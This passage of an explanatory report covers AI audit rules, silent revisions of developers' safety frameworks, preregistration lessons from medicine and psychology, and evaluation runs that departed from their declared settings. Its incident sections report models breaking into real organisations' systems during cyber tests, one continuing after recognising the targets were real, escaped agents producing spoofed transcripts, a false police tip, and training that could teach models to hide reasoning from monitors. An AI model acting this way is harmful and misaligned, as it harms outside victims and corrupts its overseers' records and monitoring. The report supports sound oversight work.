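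- They may not take an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
- Their report must describe its scope and limits, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and how it will fix any deficiencies. It must include a signed and dated statement of compliance.
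- They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

The last duty would make a registered auditor a reasonable second record holder. If Tarn's declaration were among the supporting documents, the auditor would have to preserve it.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of Independent Verification Organizations, which must show the state their expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires AI developers to get an audit. The incentive is indirect, because an audit under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive if somebody sues the company over harm from a model. California does require independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots, under SB 1119, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

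Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered the state to move faster, and it must publish its criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027. The law firm's summary gives two dates for opening the auditors' registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside AI companies and having them check safety frameworks and risk assessments. If these checks were required, they would help Tarn's readers more than the two laws do now.

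The White House accord is the broadest and loosest of these measures. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

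The external auditor is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". As with a Type 2 report, the auditor has to examine how they operate, so reviewing documents is not enough. But only the company can say what it intended. If Tarn never wrote down a threshold, an auditor who found 0.60 on the server would have no basis for calling it wrong.

Desai mainly criticises the accord for not defining who may do these assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards.

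CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore arrive a month before the standards they need. A dated list of settings like Tarn's would give them something definite to check until then.

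## Whether protocols fixed in advance stay fixed

A dated list of settings helps an auditor only if the developer keeps to it or announces each change. AI companies, medical researchers and psychologists have all published plans in advance. Several studies have compared those plans with what was later done and found that unannounced changes are common, even when the original plan was public.

### Safety frameworks and their changelogs

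An AI company's safety framework sets out how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. It is broader than an evaluation protocol, but it often includes the thresholds the company will use to judge test results. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks, along with each company's own account of its revisions, such as a changelog, an announcement or a *redline* (a copy with every edit marked). Seven of the developers had published at least two versions, so Zhu could trace 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

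A commitment here is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly. Zhu counts a change as *material* if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked what someone who read only the company's account would learn. The change is *announced* if the account identifies it and its direction, *partially announced* if the account names only the commitment or its general group, and *silent* if the account does neither. The *silent revision rate* then has a strict and a lenient form:

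strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Four changes from the study show how the coding works:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Company's account | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No external release of a model at the "high" risk threshold | Release allowed if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Changelog gives the old and new rules | Announced |
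| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold at AI progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Accelerating "from historical rates" | Definitions "sharpened" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | Will continue to enable external research and government access | An optional clause on third-party evaluation | No mention in 12 changelog items | Silent |

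Eight of the 12 pairs of versions came with a published account of what changed. xAI published none for its four revisions, so the rates here exclude them. Across the other eight, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were undisclosed on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. For the 134 changes (34%) that were undisclosed only on the strict reading, a reader would know roughly where to look but would have to compare the two versions to find the change.

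The rate also depends on how finely the document is divided. If a framework states one promise in three sentences and the changelog covers none of them, they count as three silent changes. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore referred to both kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to say plainly that a commitment had become weaker than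 that one had become stronger.

The evidence for that difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Zhu's significance test gives a p-value of 0.022, but it assumes that changes are independent, and changes in one revision usually come from the same few people. Comparing whole revisions avoids this problem. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If either outcome were equally likely in each revision, at least seven would show this pattern about 3.5% of the time. But four of the revisions contained no more than four strengthenings each, so recoding a single change could reverse the result for some of them.

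### Judgements made by AI models

A system based on Anthropic's Claude models first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest. Later, three more Claude runs repeated the coding, and Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments where any run disagreed with the existing codes. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who had also written the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. Zhu calls this the study's most consequential limitation.

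Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On the announcement question, their agreement was 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether the company had announced a change fully or only partially.

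These judgements affected the lenient rate most. It fell from 53% to 30% as Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Anthropic's models also coded documents that included the company's own frameworks, which is another reason to want human coders with no connection to any of the companies. Zhu has released the documents and every coding decision, so others can do this work.

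Some of the findings barely depend on coding. Companies replaced nine files without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but Meta's replacement of version 1.1 deleted "match or" from a phrase about models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which narrowed the scope of its whole framework. A hash filed with a record holder would have exposed the replacement immediately. An independent copy would also help with Anthropic's separate compliance framework. Its changelog describes four versions, but only the newest is still on the company's portal, so readers can't check the changes Anthropic reports.

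### Long explanations and complete lists

Anthropic's account of its largest traced revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, runs to more than 14,000 words. In it, the company explains at length why it loosened commitments it had made on its own, but on a strict reading the account does not mention 58 of the 86 material changes. One of these was the removal of a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

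A later and much smaller revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, came with a redline that marks all five material changes. On a strict reading, the two written summaries published with it omit two of the five. Across the eight revisions, the share of material changes left unmentioned tended to be lower when the changelog listed more separate items, and depended less on the changelog's length. Eight cases are too few to measure either relationship well.

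Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. California and the EU already require companies to explain revisions, but a general explanation can satisfy both. A full list would be easy for Tarn because its declaration has only eight items. If Tarn amends the declaration and keeps the old random value for every unchanged item, only the changed items get new leaf hashes. Anyone who compares the old and new leaves can then see that item 4 changed, without learning the threshold. Like a redline, this comparison doesn't reveal the direction of the change, so Tarn would also have to state whether the classifier now blocks more or less.

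### Switched outcomes in medical trials

Medical researchers have registered trials for much longer than AI companies have published frameworks. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries. A registration names the trial's *primary outcome*, the main measure researchers will use to judge the treatment. Without a registration, a team that had planned to count deaths could find no difference, notice an improvement in a blood test, and claim that the trial was designed to measure the blood test result.

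In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, 67 in all, and compared the reported outcomes with those in the pre-trial protocol or registry entry. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new.

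The COMPare team found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of the 67 trials and wrote to the journal each time. The five journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. All five had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to disclose such changes. Registration made the discrepancies detectable, but neither the authors nor the editors had corrected them before the COMPare team compared the documents.

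Some editors disputed the method. *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the five journals, objected that registry entries can be vague or out of date. The concern is reasonable, because only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol written before the trial began, and a short registry entry may leave room for honest disagreement about what the researchers planned. An entry that reads "cardiovascular health at one year" would be hard to enforce. Tarn's "fewer than 20 completed attacks in 1,000 attempts" leaves much less to interpret, though it still depends on what counts as a completed attack.

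### Results before and after registration

If registration stops researchers from choosing their outcomes afterwards, successful trials should become rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked for this change in 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, after registration became standard, only 2 (8%) did.

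In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on another measure of cardiovascular health. If they had been free to report that measure as the main result, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. This fits the idea that earlier researchers had used that freedom and that registration removed it.

But the comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, because other things changed over the same decades. Ordinary care for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add a benefit. Researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects, and reporting standards became stricter around the same time. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a few explanations, including a shift from placebos to active treatments as the comparison. But they had no group of similar unregistered trials from the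 later period, so they couldn't separate the effect of registration from that of the other changes after 2000.

Zhu's data allow a similar comparison for AI, with the opposite result. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. The two groups contain very few revisions and a different mix of companies, so we can't conclude that the law made companies more secretive.

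In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared registered reports with ordinary psychology papers from the same era. For a *registered report*, the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study, whatever the results, before the researchers collect data. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers.

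This comparison may be skewed because researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, and may choose it for ideas they doubt. More than half of the 71 registered reports were replications, and people often replicate a finding because they suspect it is wrong. Among the 30 on original questions, the share was 50%, so replications explain only a small part of the gap. A registered report also combines a fixed plan with guaranteed publication, and the comparison can't show which matters more.

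The 96% figure looks implausible even without a comparison group. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, P the chance that a study detects a true effect, and α the chance that it reports an effect that isn't there, usually 5%. The share of positive results should then be:

positive share = πP + (1 − π)α

The share of positive results can't exceed P, the share of true effects that studies detect, as long as P is larger than the false positive rate α. A literature with 96% positive results would therefore need studies that detect at least 96% of true effects and hypotheses that are nearly all true. A rate of 44% is much easier to believe. If studies detect 90% of true effects and α is 5%, about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

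Replications support this suspicion. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

### Plans for experiments on AI agents

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents make this problem worse. A psychologist who wants to try another version of a study has to recruit and pay more people, but someone testing a language model can change the prompt, the temperature or the rule for handling refusals and rerun the test within seconds for a few cents. The published paper usually reports only one version.

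To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro ran one experiment in 2,430 versions. It tested for *anchoring*, the tendency of people to give estimates close to a number they have just seen (the anchor), even an irrelevant one. The versions varied the model family, the system prompt, the question, the distance and presentation of the anchor, and how extreme answers were handled. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could report three models that all appeared to anchor, which would look like a careful check, but the researcher might have picked those three from the full set.

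Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template to limit this freedom. Researchers fill in the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the limits on tokens and retries, and the rules for excluding malformed answers or refusals. Because a provider can update a model without renaming it, they also give the access date, or a hash of the weights if those are public. These fields cover several of the eight items in Tarn's declaration.

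Researchers also have to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the final hypotheses. For Tarn, this would mean declaring how many token limits and scoring rules it had tried in private before settling on its final ones. Researchers must also attest that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about this but argues that a written statement makes lying riskier. So far the template is a proposal, and nobody has shown that using it changes what researchers report.

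The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration adds little when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a good result. Horton's position makes some sense for public models, since a sceptic can rerun the experiment just as cheaply, but less for a safety test like Tarn's, where outsiders may have neither the weights nor the private tasks.

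Plans may also have to change for good reasons. Vaccaro's template allows a change if the researcher has written a rule for it beforehand, such as a rule to use harder questions if a pilot run scores above 90%. Tarn could include a similar rule in item 8, for example that if more than 5% of attempts crash, the evaluator will fix the fault and repeat all 1,000. Without such a rule, Tarn could decide whether a crash mattered after seeing which attempts it affected.

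### Three studies that disclosed their departures

A few recent AI studies include detailed accounts of their departures from their plans, among them Gracia's study of corrected errors in training data. Besides the three timestamps that came minutes after the first results, Gracia disclosed a departure that matters more for the findings.

Gracia planned to trust a rule for finding uncorrected errors in a set of legal texts only if it passed a check on 30 examples. It got 24 right, which was too few to pass. After reading the failures, Gracia revised the rule without timestamping the new version, and the revised rule got all 30 examples in a fresh sample right. The study's main figure, that 95.5% of the testable errors remain uncorrected, depends on the revised rule. The result on the fresh sample is fairly reassuring, but readers can judge the change only because Gracia disclosed it. Gracia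 also says the preregistration establishes traceability rather than bold predictions, because part of the result was already known when some of the predictions were made.

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, logged 147 amendments to their plan. They studied how rankings of AI models change when the scoring changes but the models' answers don't. In one case, they compared two systems that extract facts from documents, measuring how much worse each performed when the relevant facts were spread over several sentences. With the original answer key, the first system's drop was larger by 0.0309. With a corrected key and the same answers, the second system's drop was larger by 0.0053, which is small enough to be a tie. A protocol that names a benchmark but not the version of its answer key therefore lets evaluators pick the more favourable version.

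The number of amendments doesn't show whether the study kept to its plan. A careful team's 147 small repairs might matter less than a careless team's two amendments that change the conclusion. Readers need to know which amendments came after the results and which ones affected a claim. Lu and colleagues report that their method for combining scoring rules performs about as well as the best single rule, within a margin of 0.10, but they label this result exploratory because they chose the margin after freezing the plan.

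They also kept predictions that failed. They had predicted a correlation of at least 0.7 between two measures and found −0.963. They later decided that the test was badly designed and couldn't support either conclusion, but they weren't free to drop the result and still report it as a failure.

A fixed pass mark can also turn an apparent success into a failure. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) built a small model that answers easy database questions and passes the hard ones to a more expensive AI agent. Before their first registered run, they required a cost saving of at least 30% and a time saving of at least 25%. The run cut cost by 29.9% and time by 12.3%. Without the declared limits, most readers would probably have seen the 29.9% cost saving as a success. The paper reports the failure in its body, but its abstract gives a saving of 33.3% from a later registered test,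 so even an honest record is most useful when readers see the whole series of tests.

### Twenty-seven private variants

In these three studies, readers can follow the changes because the researchers published them. Selection is much harder to detect when somebody runs many tests and publishes only the best result, even if every test follows the same rules. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Developers could withhold scores they didn't want to publish.

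Testing many variants is normal in product development, and the best of 27 may be better than the others. But part of its lead will be luck, for the same reason that Tarn could expect a passing result among 27 declarations. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models, the copies scored 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them.

The ranking's operators replied that any developer could test unreleased models and that their policy had been public for more than a year. This fairly answers the charge of secret favours, but it doesn't show how many attempts lie behind a particular score. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same ranking, so they also had an interest in the outcome, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

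Nobody outside the companies had a list of the private tests, so Singh and colleagues estimated the number by asking the anonymous models who had made them. This method can miss models or misidentify them. A public register would have made it unnecessary, and the ranking's operators already had the information to create one, because every variant went through their system. Each entry could give the developer, the date and a variant number without revealing anything about how the model worked.

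Singh and colleagues recommended that the operators limit the number of private variants and stop developers from withdrawing scores after submitting a model. The operators could also discard the votes used to choose the winning variant and score it again on new ones. Its score would probably fall if it had won only by luck, while rescoring a variant that really was better would only delay Meta.

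## Runs that departed from their declared settings

Somebody has to examine a run to find out whether it departed from its declared settings. Comparing versions of the published plan, which anyone can do, reveals only changes to the plan. Since 2025, AI companies have disclosed several runs that departed from their settings. Most of the departures appear to have been accidents, and at least one went unnoticed for months.

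### An open connection in a sealed test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, concerns capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access.

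The test environment in fact had internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection. As is usual in such tests, the models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions, which was safe only if the environment was isolated.

In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Four of those runs affected the same organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of its production data. The fictional target in that exercise happened to share its name with a real website.

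Anthropic found the open connection by searching its transcripts, not by checking settings. It began looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

The first search turned out to be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from September, explains that the company had relied on AI agents to search quickly, and that they missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic then searched far more widely:

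| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | Three incidents |
| August | The set missed in July | A fourth incident |
| After the fourth incident | About 481 million, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million | The same four, and nothing else as severe |

According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the four incidents involved seven runs, and the same partner had built all the exercises.

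Anthropic says the companies could have found the problem sooner by testing every route to the internet before the runs, monitoring the logs live, or reading transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Testing the routes probably takes the least work, and a logged connection test at the start of each run could have exposed the January fault that month.

A hash of the prompt would still have matched, and hardware attestation of the model's server wouldn't have covered the partner's network. But a declaration that both companies had to sign might have exposed the misunderstanding, because Irregular would have had to confirm a line such as "network access: the test network only".

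The wrong setting also changed what the test measured. Because the prompt ruled out internet access, the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. When there were signs that the targets were real, the models responded differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and continued, Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an internal research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these three uncontrolled cases.

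In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as both. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The later account seems to fit the evidence better. An open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why one of them carried on after recognising where it was.

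### Checking that a sandbox is sealed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and wrote a new procedure for them. It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the procedure, and says it follows the same rules itself. They cover the *sandbox*, the isolated computing environment in which a test runs, and the run that follows:

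1. Block every outside connection except the one to the model, and verify this before each evaluation.
2. Have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. People supervise closely, the internet stays off, and the model has to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, all this happens inside a second sandbox.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.
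4. State the limits of the exercise in the prompt as instructions.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes outside those limits.

Step 4 replaces sentences like "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet", which still applies if a misconfigured router gives the model access. A model that believes the original sentence in that situation may mistake real systems for simulated ones.

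Step 1 would have caught the open connection. Step 2 tests for flaws in a sandbox that everyone believes is sealed, and its result is harder to interpret. If the model doesn't get out, that shows only that this model didn't find and report a way out in the time it had. A later model might find one, or a model might hold back during the check.

The live monitoring is a substantial change for Anthropic, which had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally only used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its new classifier is designed to block an attempted escape before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person.

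The five steps don't require the tester to file the results with anyone else. Tarn's evaluator could send them to the registry on 8 March, before the first attempt, to provide dated execution evidence for item 7 (network access).

### Graders that saw the reasoning

Training runs can depart from a developer's rules too. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a simple program or another AI model. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers generally try to keep graders from seeing it, because if a grader gives a low score when the reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

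This matters later because safety monitors read the same reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final answers. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. If training had taught Tarn-3 to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, Tarn's monitor could still read the reasoning in 100% of sessions, as declared, but it would catch less.

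Anthropic's rule was to avoid training against chains of thought. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

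Some of this code may have checked only whether the model had finished the task, in which case the reasoning would not have affected the score. But Anthropic says that the reasoning also reached preference models in some cases. These models rate how good a response is, so the reasoning could have affected their ratings.

OpenAI made a similar mistake and published its own analysis. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* cites OpenAI's figure that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts.

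OpenAI found the problem by building a system that detects this kind of exposure and running it on past training runs. Anthropic traced its case to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training tasks. In April 2026 it froze changes to those tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for various faults, and required each repaired task to pass a new review. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer.

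METR, an outside reviewer, asked Anthropic for specific assurances while preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and followed up with written questions and interviews. Its questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about training methods that might make models' reasoning harder to monitor.

Someone could have found both companies' errors sooner by looking at what the graders received. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1.5% are affected, the sample has to be 199. A program could also rewrite the reasoning in a recorded attempt, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the score changes. Both checks take little work, but the person doing them has to know that graders aren't supposed to see the reasoning.

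It is still unclear how much the exposure changed the models. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets is plausible. OpenAI concluded that substantial damage to its models was unlikely because letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a standard measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

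Redwood Research mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If graders ordinarily disagree around 3% of the time, this comparison can't rule out an extra 1% caused by the reasoning.

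The review gives an example of how a small effect could matter. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those. The lower scores would then apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of all training attempts, or 15 per million (the review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). Over a very large training run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood considers it plausible but unlikely (roughly 3%) that the training suppressed signs of this kind. OpenAI staff also thought the example unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

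Other threats to monitoring may be larger than accidental grading. The review points out that developers also train new models on earlier models' outputs, which could pass on bad habits, and that rewarding good answers can change the reasoning indirectly. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decrease in monitorability for Astra compared with GPT-5.6. That decrease may not have come from graders seeing the reasoning.

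These are all training settings, which a hash of the finished weights doesn't reveal, so a record made just before an evaluation would have to cover them explicitly. Tarn could add a ninth item, "no grader received the model's reasoning", but by March this would be a claim about the past. To support it, Tarn would need to have saved the graders' inputs and sent their hashes to the record holder throughout training.

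### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and publicly released its weights. The announcement included a score of 1417 on the public ranking Chatbot Arena, enough for second place, but the version Meta tested there was different from the one it released. Meta described the tested version in the announcement as an experimental chat version, and stated in a note to one of the charts that it was optimised for conversation.

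Meta disclosed that the versions differed, but readers could easily miss the disclosure. Someone who saw the score and downloaded Maverick would get a different version from the one that was scored.

Users soon noticed that the version on the ranking gave longer and chattier answers than the released one, with many more emojis. Within days LMArena, which runs the ranking, said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model tuned to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge for themselves, and added the released version to the ranking, where it placed around 32nd.

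These statements establish that Meta had tuned the ranked version for conversation and released a different model. They don't describe how Meta tuned the ranked version, so it isn't clear from them how much of the gap in rank came from the weights and how much from other settings, such as a system prompt.

Comparing hashes could have exposed the mismatch on the first day. LMArena could have required a hash of the weights behind each entry, and anyone could have compared it with the hash of the downloaded files. If the model ran on Meta's servers, LMArena would have had to trust Meta's hash or statistically compare the model's answers with those of the public copy. The statistical check would probably have worked because the two versions wrote so differently.

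In this case, the test may have run as Meta intended, but readers then mistakenly applied the result to the released product. A ranking can prevent this by showing the hash next to the score and marking any entry whose weights nobody can download.

### Isolation that was in place and failed

In OpenAI's incident of July 2026, as in Anthropic's, models reached another organisation's real systems during a test. But OpenAI had put isolation in place. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability, while Claude used a path that was already open.

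If OpenAI had filed a declaration before the test that fully described the isolated environment, the declaration would have been accurate, and an inspector who compared it with the server that morning would have found that they matched. The isolation was still inadequate, and no one could have learned that from even a perfect record of the settings.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. METR then investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

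Spoofed transcripts are a serious problem for execution evidence because an inspector who samples them may be reading a false account. Logs are safer when they are written by a separate machine that the tested model can't reach. Network records from outside the sandbox might also have revealed the escape as it happened. A supervised escape attempt, like the one in Anthropic's later procedure, would have been the best chance of finding the flaw beforehand, though many such attempts can miss a previously unknown vulnerability.

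AISI's hacking exercise, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, differs from both cases. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so checking the network setting would have found no error.

### How common such gaps are

These cases can't show how often runs depart from their declared settings. Developers can report only what they have found, and Anthropic started looking after a competitor's disclosure. Its first search missed an incident that was discovered only because the company was preparing to show its records to an outsider. A developer that has reported nothing may have better controls, may not have looked, or may have chosen not to publish.

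The published counts also mix up settings and consequences. The six runs found in July are those in which a model broke into something, but many more may have had an open connection. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that a count of break-ins would miss, because models had used them without compromising anything outside the sandbox.

Cases with victims are also more likely to be discovered. If Tarn's engineer leaves the classifier at 0.60, the model looks a little safer than it is, but no company finds an intruder in its systems and Tarn has no obvious reason to search its logs.

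The number of cases also depends on what investigators look for. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions from its review of evaluation transcripts, as described in Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. In one case, a model instructed to perform example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic has since dropped some of the public evaluations involved and moved or rebuilt others so they don't touch live websites. These actions matter for safety, but they don't by themselves show that anyone misconfigured a test, so adding them to the earlier incidents wouldn't give a rate of misconfiguration.

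Searching is also expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could search on that scale, and that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them. A developer with poor logs may therefore have less to report than one with good logs.

To estimate fairly how often runs depart from their declared settings, outsiders would need to check a random sample of runs at many developers, including those that have never reported a problem. They would have to compare each run's settings with a declaration fixed beforehand and count every departure, whether or not it caused harm.
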